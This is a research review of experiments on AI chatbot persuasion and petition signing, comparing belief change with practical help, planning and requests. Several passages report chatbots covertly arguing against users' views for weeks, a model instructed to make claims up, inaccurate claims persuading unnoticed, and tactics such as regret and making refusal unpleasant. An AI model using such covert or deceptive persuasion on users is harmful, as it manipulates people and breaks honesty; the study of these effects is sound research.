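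Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, compared encouragement with help making a plan in an experiment with 287,228 registered Democrats before the 2008 presidential primary in Pennsylvania. Some people received a call encouraging them to vote. A second group was also asked whether they intended to vote, and a third was asked that and then what time they would go, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Only the planning call had a statistically detectable effect on turnout. Encouragement alone evidently did little, though finding a detectable effect for only one call is weaker evidence of a difference between the calls than testing them directly against each other.

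Turnout was 43.8 per cent among people assigned to the planning call and 42.9 per cent in the group that was not called. Nickerson and Rogers estimate that the call raised turnout by 4.1 points among people who answered, which implies that about 22 per cent of those assigned to it did. Among people who answered and were the only eligible voter in their household, the effect was 9.1 points. The call had no significant effect in households with more than one eligible voter, probably because people who live with another voter have already discussed when they will vote and so have a plan.

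The Behavioral Scientist also describes a cervical screening trial by Sheeran and Orbell with 114 women at a rural English medical practice. Of those who had written down when, where and how they would make an appointment, 92 per cent attended, compared with 69 per cent of the control group. These women were unusually willing, since only half of those sent the questionnaire had returned it.

| Action | Without a plan | With a plan | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
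|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetanus shot | 3% | 28% | 25 | 2.5 |
| Cervical screening | 69% | 92% | 23 | 1.6 |
| Flu shot | 33.1% | 37.3% | 4.2 | 0.18 |
| Voting (including people not reached) | 42.9% | 43.8% | 0.9 | 0.04 |

Effects were huge in the two small trials but modest in the two large ones. Multiplying the change in log-odds by 0.55 gives an approximate *d* of 0.10 for the flu shots, which is closer to the corrected averages than to the famous 0.65.

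When people have to repeat an action, making a plan may not have even a modest effect. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, randomly divided 877 members of a private gym into two groups. One group chose the days and times they would go over the next two weeks, and the other recorded the days they had exercised in the previous two weeks. The plans made no difference to how often people went.

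The gym plans may have failed because members seldom stay away out of forgetfulness. Every visit takes effort, and a plan does not make the exercise less tiring. Melum and Martiny-Huenger argue instead that "Thursday at 6pm" is a poor trigger because people do not perceive a time of day the way they perceive an object or event. That explanation may be weaker, since the flu-shot letter also asked for a date and time, and it worked.

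### Filling in the form

Plans help people get past an obstacle that is still there. In another group of trials, researchers compared removing the obstacle with giving people information about it.

American students who want federal money for college must complete the FAFSA, a form that used to have more than a hundred questions. Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*, worked with H&R Block, which prepares tax returns and so already had many of the answers. For one random group of low-income families, its staff copied the tax details into the form, asked the remaining questions and offered to submit it. This took about eight minutes. The staff also told each family how much aid to expect and what nearby colleges charged. A second group received the same information and encouragement to apply, but no help with the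 form.

Help with the form raised the share of final-year school students who completed two years of college within the next three years from 28 to 36 per cent. Families who received the same estimates and encouragement without the help did no better than families who received none of these. Practical help therefore had a detectable effect, while trying to change people's beliefs and asking them to act did not. The setting was favourable, however, because the families were already sitting with someone who had their papers and whom they trusted with their taxes.

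In France, people who moved house used to have to register to vote again, usually well before an election. Braconnier, Dormagen and Pons (2017), in *Voter Registration Costs and Disenfranchisement*, sent canvassers to a random selection from 20,500 apartments before the 2012 elections. Some canvassers explained how to register, and others offered to register people on the spot, which spared them a trip to the town hall. Both kinds of visit raised registration, but offering to register people at home raised it more.

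Information worked here, unlike in the college trial. The canvassers told people how to do something, and finding that out is part of the effort of doing it. The H&R Block families mostly learned how much they stood to gain, which is closer to an argument for applying.

Of those who registered because of the visits, 93 per cent voted at least once that year, so the canvassers had not simply added indifferent people to the rolls. The newly registered also became more interested in the elections and better informed about them. Practical help can look like persuasion when, as here, it makes an action easier and a change of mind follows.

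### Removing obstacles compared with changing beliefs

Reviews of many more studies reach similar conclusions. In *Increasing Vaccination* (2017), Brewer, Chapman and colleagues compared three approaches: changing what people think and feel about vaccines, using social influence, and helping people act on their existing views. The third includes reminders, appointments made in advance, and vaccination at work or school. They judged it by far the most effective.

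Albarracín and colleagues used existing meta-analyses from all fields to rank what behavioural programmes try to change. Attempts to change knowledge, beliefs or general attitudes had negligible effects on behaviour. So did telling people about vaccines (an odds ratio of 1.04, where 1 means no effect) and correcting misinformation about them (0.94). Attempts to change attitudes to a specific act had small effects, as did reminders and training in how to carry out an act, a category in which the review places if-then plans. Support from other people had medium effects. Only access, meaning money, transport or other resources that make an action possible or easier, had large effects. Providing transport to vaccination sites, or opening sites nearby, doubled the number of people vaccinated.

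The review by Albarracín and colleagues strongly supports the idea that making an action easier changes behaviour, but it applies less directly to AI. "Access" in the review includes health insurance, free transport and taxes on alcohol, none of which a chatbot can provide. Access also doesn't always work, since small business loans, which count as access, had no effect on women's control over household spending. And the ranking compares averages from different behaviours and populations, so it can't show that access would work better than persuasion for any particular action. Albarracín and colleagues call for more trials that test different intervention targets under the same conditions.

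A modest effect can also matter more than its label suggests. In the H&R Block trial, eight more students in every hundred finished two years of college after eight minutes of help. That corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.45, which only just counts as small on the review's scale.

The weak results for beliefs have a more serious limitation, because most of these studies tested attempts to change beliefs rather than the effect of beliefs that had actually changed. A poster or television campaign that convinces no one will not change their behaviour either. Mass-media health campaigns, for example, had a correlation of only 0.05 with changes in behaviour. A chatbot that answers a person's own objections might convince far more people than a poster does, and their behaviour could then change too. The result for academic ability suggests that behaviour often would not change, but that result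 covers only one belief and one outcome.

### What this predicts for AI persuaders

A chatbot that helps people plan should make those who already agree more likely to act, but have little effect on opponents. If Keller and colleagues are right, undecided people need arguments first, and further argument is wasted on people who have decided. A chatbot has an advantage over a letter or leaflet because it can ask whether someone has decided.

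A plan should also help more when the person can't act right away. Plans seem to work mainly by reminding people of an intention at the right moment, so they are most useful for something like an appointment next week or an election next month. Someone with the petition open in front of her has almost no time to forget it. An AI prompted to ask for plans may therefore add little in an experiment where people sign right after the conversation, even if the same prompts would help with something they had to do days later. The gym trial gives reason to doubt that a timetable alone would let an AI coach achieve much with repeated effort such as exercise.

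Completing a form for people could help them more than any plan, if the form is what stops them. A chatbot could easily give the kind of help H&R Block gave, because the work consisted of putting known facts in the right boxes and asking for the rest. Help can make much less difference to a petition that needs only a name and an email address. AI help should therefore have its largest effects where willing people face long and confusing procedures, such as applying for benefits, rather than in the quick online actions that are easiest for researchers to study.

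A conversation can also combine argument and planning. Prestwich and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who received both a motivational exercise and an if-then plan did better than people who received only one. A persuader that can choose its methods therefore has good reason to use both.

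## How AI changes beliefs, and how long the change lasts

In experiments published since late 2025, talking with a chatbot for a few minutes moved people's opinions on policy by around ten points on a 100-point scale, more than champion debaters did. If new beliefs lead to action, AI should be very good at getting people to act.

### How far one conversation moves opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence. Its three experiments collected 76,977 sets of answers from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Each person rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that the researchers had told to be persuasive, and rated it again. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still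 be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

Models given the most effective instructions raised average agreement by 10.6 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Combining the best model, instructions and training would raise this to an estimated 15.9 points, and to 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message written by the same model.

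Opinions of well-known politicians are harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to chatbots that argued for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

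In a commentary on both papers, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the American effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100. That is small compared with the British results but large compared with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The effect was more than ten points when Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Few voters are likely to have had settled views on that measure, whereas most had known of Donald Trump for years.

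In Canada and Poland, people who talked with a chatbot promoting one candidate were 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for that candidate than people who talked with a chatbot promoting the rival. Each chatbot's own effect was smaller, because this gap combines the effects of both. Among Canadians who talked with the chatbot promoting Mark Carney, for example, the share intending to vote for him rose by 5 points.

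The idea that AI persuaders work by making it easier to act can't explain these results, because giving a policy a higher rating is no easier after a conversation than before it. Asking people to vote didn't seem to help much either. Lin and colleagues classified the chatbots' messages by 27 strategies, and Vargiu and Nai report that factual information was among the strongest predictors of success, while explicit calls to vote were less common and less persuasive.

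### Facts did more than stories or flattery of values

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, and was 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that human campaigners use, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than that basic instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy as an expression of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing begins by drawing out the listener's views. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

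The researchers also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Instructions that led the AI to make more claims also made it more persuasive (*r* = 0.77, though with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.99), and each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of agreement.

Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by telling some chatbots to avoid them. This did not always eliminate the chatbots' effect on intended votes. The chatbot for the Canadian Conservative Pierre Poilievre raised his share of intended votes by 7.2 points with facts and by 2.5 without them, but the difference in intended votes was not significant for Carney or either Polish candidate.

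### AI against debaters and canvassers

In mid-2025 it was still unclear whether AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between the two. Most comparisons involved single messages, often from models that were already old.

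Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with much stronger human persuaders. Members of the public each discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 debaters who had reached the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose the questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

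| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 50 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

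The debaters could not type fast enough to write as much as the AI. They took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In the second study, the researchers therefore limited some of the AI's replies to about the debaters' length and delayed them by about the time a debater took to write one. The AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6). The conversations had as many exchanges as before. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned less from it by a similar margin. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it fell by about half as much.

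This is good evidence that AI's advantage comes from how much it can write. It is weaker evidence that the claims in particular are responsible, because the restriction also made the messages shorter and slower. Long replies that arrive instantly might persuade partly by leaving people less time to think of objections.

Other results do suggest that the claims themselves persuade people. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect (*R*² = 0.89). The relationship was just as close among the human groups alone, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. However, these are correlations, and persuaders who make more claims may differ in other ways.

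Later claims also seem to add less than earlier ones. At the *Science* paper's rate of 0.3 points per claim, the unrestricted AI's 25 extra claims should have added 7.5 points, but it beat the slowed version by only 4.2.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The belief explanation fits all three, but in the last case people would be responding to an impression of the evidence rather than its content.

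### Whether the claims have to be true

The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims (*R*² = 0.75), so inaccurate claims apparently helped too. Participants were poor at noticing them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (*r* = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

False claims are not necessarily more persuasive than true ones. In one arm of the *Science* study, researchers told a model to make things up. It made slightly more inaccurate claims than when told to use facts, but was no more persuasive. However, pushing a model to supply more information tends to make it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests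 that models may run out of reliable facts and start to use weaker material.

### How long the change lasts

A rating given right after a conversation may partly reflect politeness or a guess at what the researchers hope to find. Ratings given weeks or months later are less likely to reflect either.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked their participants to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 did. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it covers a much longer period than earlier ones.

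More of the effect lasted in studies with shorter follow-ups. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues followed up with people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o, and Lin and colleagues followed up with their American voters after a little longer. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and measured their attitudes again three weeks later.

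| Study | Subject | Time since conversation | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | British policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | American candidates | Over a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | British policies | 5–10 months | 14% |

The figure for American candidates is the least secure. Lin and colleagues obtained it by checking whether the people who changed most during the conversation were still furthest from their starting point at the follow-up. When they compared the two randomly assigned groups instead, about a quarter of the effect on candidate preference remained, and it was no longer statistically detectable. They argue that the group comparison lacks statistical power because the remaining effect is so small. But only that comparison has the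 protection of random assignment. The first method could also count people who changed their minds during the study for some other reason and stayed changed.

Conversations with AI change some people's minds for months, but most of the change fades. How much this matters depends on when people have to act. Someone who can sign a petition right after the chat needs to stay convinced for only a minute. But if a campaign talks to voters in January, little of the effect may remain by November unless it talks to them again.

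### Persuasion in ordinary use

In all the experiments that found large effects, researchers paid people to discuss a particular subject. Velez and colleagues instead built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening. A second group kept the ordinary chatbot. A third group also kept it, but ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

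Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. When support for a $1,500 monthly payment was treated as a vote, the estimated effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, though the 1-point effect could be due to chance.

Velez and colleagues attribute the difference to the chatbot having too few chances to mention basic income. Even after they added prompts that encouraged people to talk about economics, 40 per cent of the first group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned it. But this can't be the whole reason, because even if those people did not change at all, the average effect on the rest was only about 0.06. The chatbot could bring up the subject only in passing and at most once in a conversation, so it had little room for the long series of claims that seems to make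 AI persuasive.

### Changed opinions and changed behaviour

The *Science* and *Nature* papers and the contests with debaters and canvassers over policy all measured what people said. Lin and colleagues asked participants how they would vote if the election were that day, but did not observe how they voted.

The people whose ratings moved most were often the furthest from acting. In the contest with human experts, 48 per cent of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with humans, depending on the group. Someone who has just crossed the middle of the scale is still unlikely to go to much trouble for her new opinion. Voting is an important exception, because a person who is already going to the polls can choose a different candidate with no extra effort, so a modest change of attitude could change how she votes.

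Vargiu and Nai note that the chatbots in the *Nature* study were better at winning over a candidate's opponents than at mobilising supporters. There was some sign of mobilisation in the United States, where supporters who talked with their own candidate's chatbot rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher than supporters who talked with the rival's. Most supporters had little room to raise their rating, since the median supporter had already answered 100 per cent. Among those who had answered below 100, the difference was 4 to 5 points.

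The Canadian results were less encouraging, as the comparison between the two chatbots showed no significant effect on supporters' likelihood of voting. Supporters who had been less than certain to vote became about 5 points more likely to say they would, but Carney supporters who had been certain became slightly less certain. Some movement of this kind happens whenever people answer the same question twice, because unusually high and low answers tend to drift back towards the average. Comparing the two chatbots avoids this problem.

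A chatbot that is good at changing people's opinions may not be as good at getting them to act. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that in the petition experiments, information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act. In a fourth study, however, their AI raised more money for charity than the canvassers did.

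## Experiments on AI and petition signing

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured opinions and actions in the same people. In their two petition experiments, a short conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not produce notably more signatures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that changing minds and getting people to act appear to be distinct processes that affect different people. If so, the large effects on policy opinions are a poor predictor of what AI can get people to do.

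### The two studies

Study 1 ran for six days in September 2025, with 8,000 participants. The researchers randomly gave each person one of eight petitions from British charities and campaign groups, on subjects including nuclear weapons, facial recognition, the voting system and the treatment of mother pigs. They also varied the AI model (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro) and the kind of conversation. Some models gave information about the petition and some about the organisation behind it, while others followed instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. Conversations averaged about five turns.

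Participants then rated the petition again, and a window opened in the survey where everyone, including the control group, could sign it.

Study 1 also measured generosity and effort. Each participant received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give any part of it to the organisation. They could raise up to £3 more by clicking a button, at 3p a click. They could also redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues describe the effects on real behaviour, including donations, as sizeable.

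The donations are some evidence that the conversations changed how people felt about the cause. The researchers had told the models to get signatures, not donations, and a conversation that only made signing easier, or only put pressure on people to sign, should not have made them more generous. The evidence is not strong, because some of the models had spent the whole conversation promoting the organisation that would receive the money, and signing may itself have led people to give.

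Study 2 followed in March 2026 with 9,950 participants. It used two models from Study 1 (GPT-4.1 and Grok 4) and two newer ones (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The researchers kept six of the petitions and added two on subjects that matter more to the public (the care of disabled children and economic inequality). Signing was the main behavioural outcome. Participants also decided whether 25p should go to the organisation, to GiveWell or to neither.

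The rise from 12.8 points in Study 1 to 19.7 in Study 2 cannot confidently be credited to better strategies alone, because some of the models and petitions also changed, as did the participants' experience. The two studies have 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, which implies that about 3,200 people took part in both. They made up roughly a third of Study 2, and the researchers had told them at the end of Study 1 what it was about. Random assignment should have spread these people evenly across the groups, so they do not bias the comparison with the control group, but they do make it harder to compare the two studies.

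Few people dropped out after the researchers assigned them to a group (4.0 per cent in Study 1 and 2.9 per cent in Study 2), and the drop-out rate did not differ detectably between models or strategies.

An effect of 19.7 percentage points is large compared with effects in research on planning and reminders. It is a rise of 1.3 in log-odds if 10 per cent of people would have signed anyway, and 0.8 if 40 per cent would have. The letters that invited employees to write down a date and time for a flu shot raised the log-odds of getting one by 0.18. But the employees still had to go to a clinic some days later, whereas the participants already had the petition on their screens.

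### Eight ways to ask for a signature

In Study 2, the researchers kept the basic instruction to get a signature and added one of eight strategies to it.

Two of the models relied on information. One presented facts, evidence and expert findings to show that the cause was important and urgent. The other gave evidence of what individual actions achieve, such as how a signature contributes to a measurable result.

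Four strategies appealed to the participant's feelings or sense of self. The emotional strategy used vivid images and descriptions of injustice to arouse empathy and outrage. The anticipated regret strategy prompted people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing. Identity labelling described the participant as someone who acts on their values, so that signing would fit that description. The commitment strategy led people from agreeing that something mattered, to saying they intended to act, to making an explicit pledge.

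The remaining models either helped people form an if-then plan or had descriptions of all the strategies and could use whichever they liked.

| Strategy | Rise in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All strategies available | 23.7 |
| If-then plans | 21.2 |
| Commitment | 20.6 |
| Emotion, regret, identity and impact (average of the four) | about 19 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The average for the middle four follows from the overall effect of 19.7, since the eight groups were about the same size.

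Most of these differences are too small to interpret. With about 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two strategies could be as large as 4.4 points. The 0.6-point gap between plans and commitment and the combined strategy's 2.5-point lead over plans could easily be due to chance. Facts about the issue did 5 points worse than plans and 4 points worse than the average of the other seven strategies. Those gaps are probably real, although with 28 possible pairs among eight strategies, a few are likely to look far apart by chance.

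*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to tell a story and whether to stress gains or losses, and found that the choice usually makes little difference. The eight strategies in Study 2 also had much of their effect in common, since even presenting the facts about the issue produced more than two-thirds of the effect of the best strategy.

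### What changed ratings did not predict signatures

The order was different for attitudes. Information drove the changes in ratings, as in earlier research on political opinions. Before Study 2, the researchers preregistered a comparison of the two information strategies with the rest, for both attitudes and behaviour. The information strategies had an advantage in changing attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence of one for petition signing.

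Participants also reported how much they had learned from the conversation. Versions of the conversation with higher average reported learning changed attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87 in Study 1 and 0.85 in Study 2. Reported learning did not correlate with the effects on signing in the same way. The correlation with attitudes may arise partly because both measures are self-reported, so a version that people enjoyed could score well on both.

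These results count against a simple form of the belief explanation, in which people learn about an issue, come to care more about it and therefore sign. They do not rule out changes in other beliefs. For example, a woman who already wants to protect trees may learn nothing new about trees but become convinced that her signature will count. Her support for the petition and the Woodland Trust would stay the same. Because of this possibility, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues built their later charity appeal around facts about what a donation achieves.

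### Supporters signed and other people changed their ratings

Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not strongly supported the petition beforehand, while the gain in signatures came mainly from those who already supported it strongly. In Study 1, the researchers counted people as prior supporters if they had rated their agreement above 5 out of 7. The rest included opponents, undecided people, and people who had answered 5, who already leaned towards the petition.

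This looks like persuasion for one group and mobilisation for the other, but under the attitude-minus-cost model, raising everyone's attitude equally could produce the same split.

Supporters who had already answered 6 or 7 could raise their rating little or not at all, so the ratings could hardly have shown it if they came to feel more strongly about the cause. This ceiling probably affected a large share of the participants, because many of the petitions concerned causes that few people would oppose outright, such as care for disabled children.

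The ceiling is not evidence that supporters' attitudes rose. The results would be the same if the conversations got supporters to act without changing their views, as the request explanation predicts. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used log-odds to check the average effects of their strategies, and running the same check on supporters and non-supporters would help to distinguish between these explanations. So would asking supporters a question that fewer of them would answer at the maximum, such as how much of their own time they would spend on the cause.

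### Did the AI make signing easier?

Every group got the same petition form at the same point in the survey, and participants filled it in themselves. Because the survey showed participants the petition, a chatbot could not make it easier to find, even by providing a link.

So links, drafts and completed forms did not produce the 12.8- and 19.7-point increases. An AI can get many people to act without giving them this kind of practical help. The experiments could not show whether such help would have raised signing further, because the effort needed to sign barely varied.

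Other barriers to signing may have varied. People had to make up their minds, hand over an email address and accept future messages from the organisation. A chatbot could reassure them about any of these. It could also make refusing more unpleasant, particularly after getting someone to say that they cared about the issue and wanted to help. In the attitude-minus-cost model, making refusal more unpleasant has the same effect as making signing easier, though most people wouldn't describe it that way.

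The conversations that had people make if-then plans may have worked mainly by getting them to promise to sign, since it is hard to agree on when and where to sign a petition without also agreeing to sign it. Planning did 5 points better than facts about the issue, which seems to favour the view that AI persuaders make it easier to act. But it did about as well as asking for commitments, and only about 2 points better than the average of the five strategies other than facts and the combined approach. Plans also usually help by reminding people to act at the right moment, and in this experiment that moment came within seconds.

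These experiments could neither confirm nor rule out the remaining explanation, that being asked to sign raised signing, because every persuading model was instructed to get a signature and the researchers did not test a chatbot that only asked. Conversations that gave facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, about three-quarters of the 21.2-point effect of the planning conversations, but part of that increase may have come from the request. If asking alone had raised signing by 14 points, the facts would have added about 2 points and the planning about 7. If asking alone had raised it by 2 points, the facts would have added about 14 and the planning about 19. The results are consistent with both cases.

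The control group is a partial substitute, because its participants had the same chance to sign after their neutral chat. The invitation in the survey window was itself a kind of request, so the measured effects are in addition to any effect of that invitation. The request explanation therefore holds only if a request made in conversation works much better than one in a window, which is plausible. Shoppers near Boston gave far more to the Salvation Army when the bell-ringer spoke to them, though they could see the kettle either way.

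### Are changes in attitude and signing unrelated?

In the petition experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no evidence that effects on attitudes correlated with effects on behaviour. The correlation was 0.05 across the fifteen versions in Study 1 and 0.18 across the eight strategies in Study 2. They ran this analysis after the fact in Study 1 but preregistered it for Study 2.

Thousands of people took part, but they are not the sample for this purpose. Each version of the conversation supplies one effect on attitudes and one effect on signing, so the correlations rest on 15 and 8 pairs of numbers. A standard method that Ronald Fisher introduced, set out in Penn State's *An Approximate Confidence Interval for Rho*, shows how uncertain that makes them. Correlations cannot go above 1 or below −1, which gives their errors a lopsided distribution. Fisher's method first converts the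 correlation to a number, *z*, whose errors roughly follow a bell curve:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of pairs. The 95 per cent interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of *z*, and the last step converts its two ends back into correlations:

*r* = (e^(2*z*) − 1) / (e^(2*z*) + 1)

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of versions (*n*) | 15 | 8 |
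| Correlation (*r*) | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| *z* | 0.050 | 0.182 |
| Standard error of *z* | 0.289 | 0.447 |
| 95% interval for *z* | −0.516 to 0.616 | −0.695 to 1.059 |
| 95% interval for *r* | −0.47 to 0.55 | −0.60 to 0.79 |

Both intervals include zero, but also quite strong positive and negative correlations. In Study 2, the strategies that change minds most could usually be the best at producing signatures, or usually the worst. The true uncertainty may be somewhat greater than the intervals indicate, because Study 1's fifteen versions shared models and kinds of conversation and so were not fully independent. Researchers would need nearly 100 versions to estimate a correlation near zero to within 0.2 either way.

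The experiments could have detected a very close relationship despite the small numbers. The same calculation for self-reported learning and attitudes gives a range of 0.65 to 0.96 in Study 1 and 0.36 to 0.97 in Study 2, both clearly above zero. If attitude change had predicted signing as well as learning predicted attitude change, the researchers would probably have noticed. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that attitude change and signing are not closely linked, but poor evidence that they are unrelated.

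Sampling error also pulls the correlation towards zero, even if the true effects are related. If the four middling strategies in Study 2 had identical effects, the standard deviation across all eight strategies would still be 2.2 points, and sampling error alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points. Up to about half of the variance in the estimated effects could therefore be noise, which no measure of attitudes can predict.

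The correlation also compares how well a version persuades one group with how well it mobilises another, because its effect on ratings comes mostly from people who were not strong supporters and its effect on signing comes mostly from people who were. The correlation could therefore be near zero even if everyone who signed did so because they had come to care more. A correlation calculated only among people in the middle of the scale, who had room to move on both measures, would be more informative.

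Finally, a correlation between versions can explain only the differences between versions. In Study 2, these differences were a few points, while every strategy with a separate effect in the table raised signing by at least 16 points. Something common to these strategies produced those 16 points. It could have been the request, the attention of a responsive partner, a change in belief that every strategy brought about, or some mixture. Even a correlation of zero would not distinguish between these explanations.

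### Earlier evidence that attitudes predict which message works

Campaigners often test messages by asking people what they think or intend, because measuring behaviour is expensive. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, examined whether this works, using 317 studies that compared two versions of a message and covered 22 kinds of variation. He checked whether the version that did better on one outcome also did better on another, and found the results "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

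In *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, Tappin and Hewitt (2024) report that the message with the larger effect on attitudes also had the larger effect on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82 per cent). For intentions, the figure was 102 of 109 (94 per cent). They calculate that agreement this frequent implies a correlation of at least 0.85 between messages' effects on what people report and their effects on what people do. Tappin and Hewitt also co-wrote the petition paper, so its lower correlations of 0.05 and 0.18 do not reflect a dispute between rival research groups.

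If effects follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r* between two outcomes, the chance that the better of two messages on one outcome is also better on the other is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the arcsine in radians. Correlations of 0.05 and 0.18 give 52 and 56 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The upper ends of the two intervals, 0.55 and 0.79, give 69 and 79 per cent.

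O'Keefe's 82 per cent is uncertain too. If the 60 comparisons were independent, its 95 per cent interval would be 70 to 89 per cent, which corresponds to correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. That range overlaps with the interval from Study 2 and almost overlaps with the one from Study 1. The two bodies of evidence still favour different conclusions, but they conflict less than they appear to from the headline numbers alone.

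Some of the remaining difference probably comes from what the researchers compared. A typical pair of messages in O'Keefe's collection might make the same case for the same act, once by describing what people could gain and once by describing what they could lose. Both messages work by argument, so the one that convinces more people should also get more of them to act. The petition strategies differed more. An expert finding about asylum seekers is meant to change what someone thinks about asylum, while a pledge is meant to get a signature from someone who already agrees. Attitudes should be a worse guide to which message gets more people to act when the messages have different aims, as they often will when an AI can choose its approach.

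The petition experiments also didn't measure intention to sign, the kind of measure O'Keefe found most accurate. The main outcomes of Study 1 were support for the petition, support for the organisation and four kinds of behaviour. A person's stated intention reflects both her attitude and anything else that makes her ready to act, so it might have followed the number of signatures much more closely than support did. If so, people who test AI persuasion could ask about intentions, which is far easier than observing real behaviour every time.

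There is less evidence from outside surveys. Tappin and Hewitt found only one public health study that had tested the same messages in both a survey and the field. It compared four text messages about Covid-19 vaccination. In the survey, messages with a video did better. When the researchers sent the texts to patients, the video did not help, but wording that suggested the dose already belonged to the patient did. The message that combined the two was the best in the survey and close to the best in the field, so a health service that relied on the survey would have chosen well. With only four messages, the result can be read as evidence either for or against using surveys to predict what works in the field.

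Studies of politics give somewhat firmer numbers. A comparison of paired survey and field results from 12 studies found a rank correlation of 0.73, and one of Swiss votes on whether to naturalise individual immigrants found 0.5. Based on this evidence, Tappin and Hewitt chose 0.5 as their best guess for how closely a message's effect in a survey matches its effect in a real campaign. That value lies inside both intervals from the petition experiments. The new results are a reason to lower the guess for conversations with AI, but not to zero.

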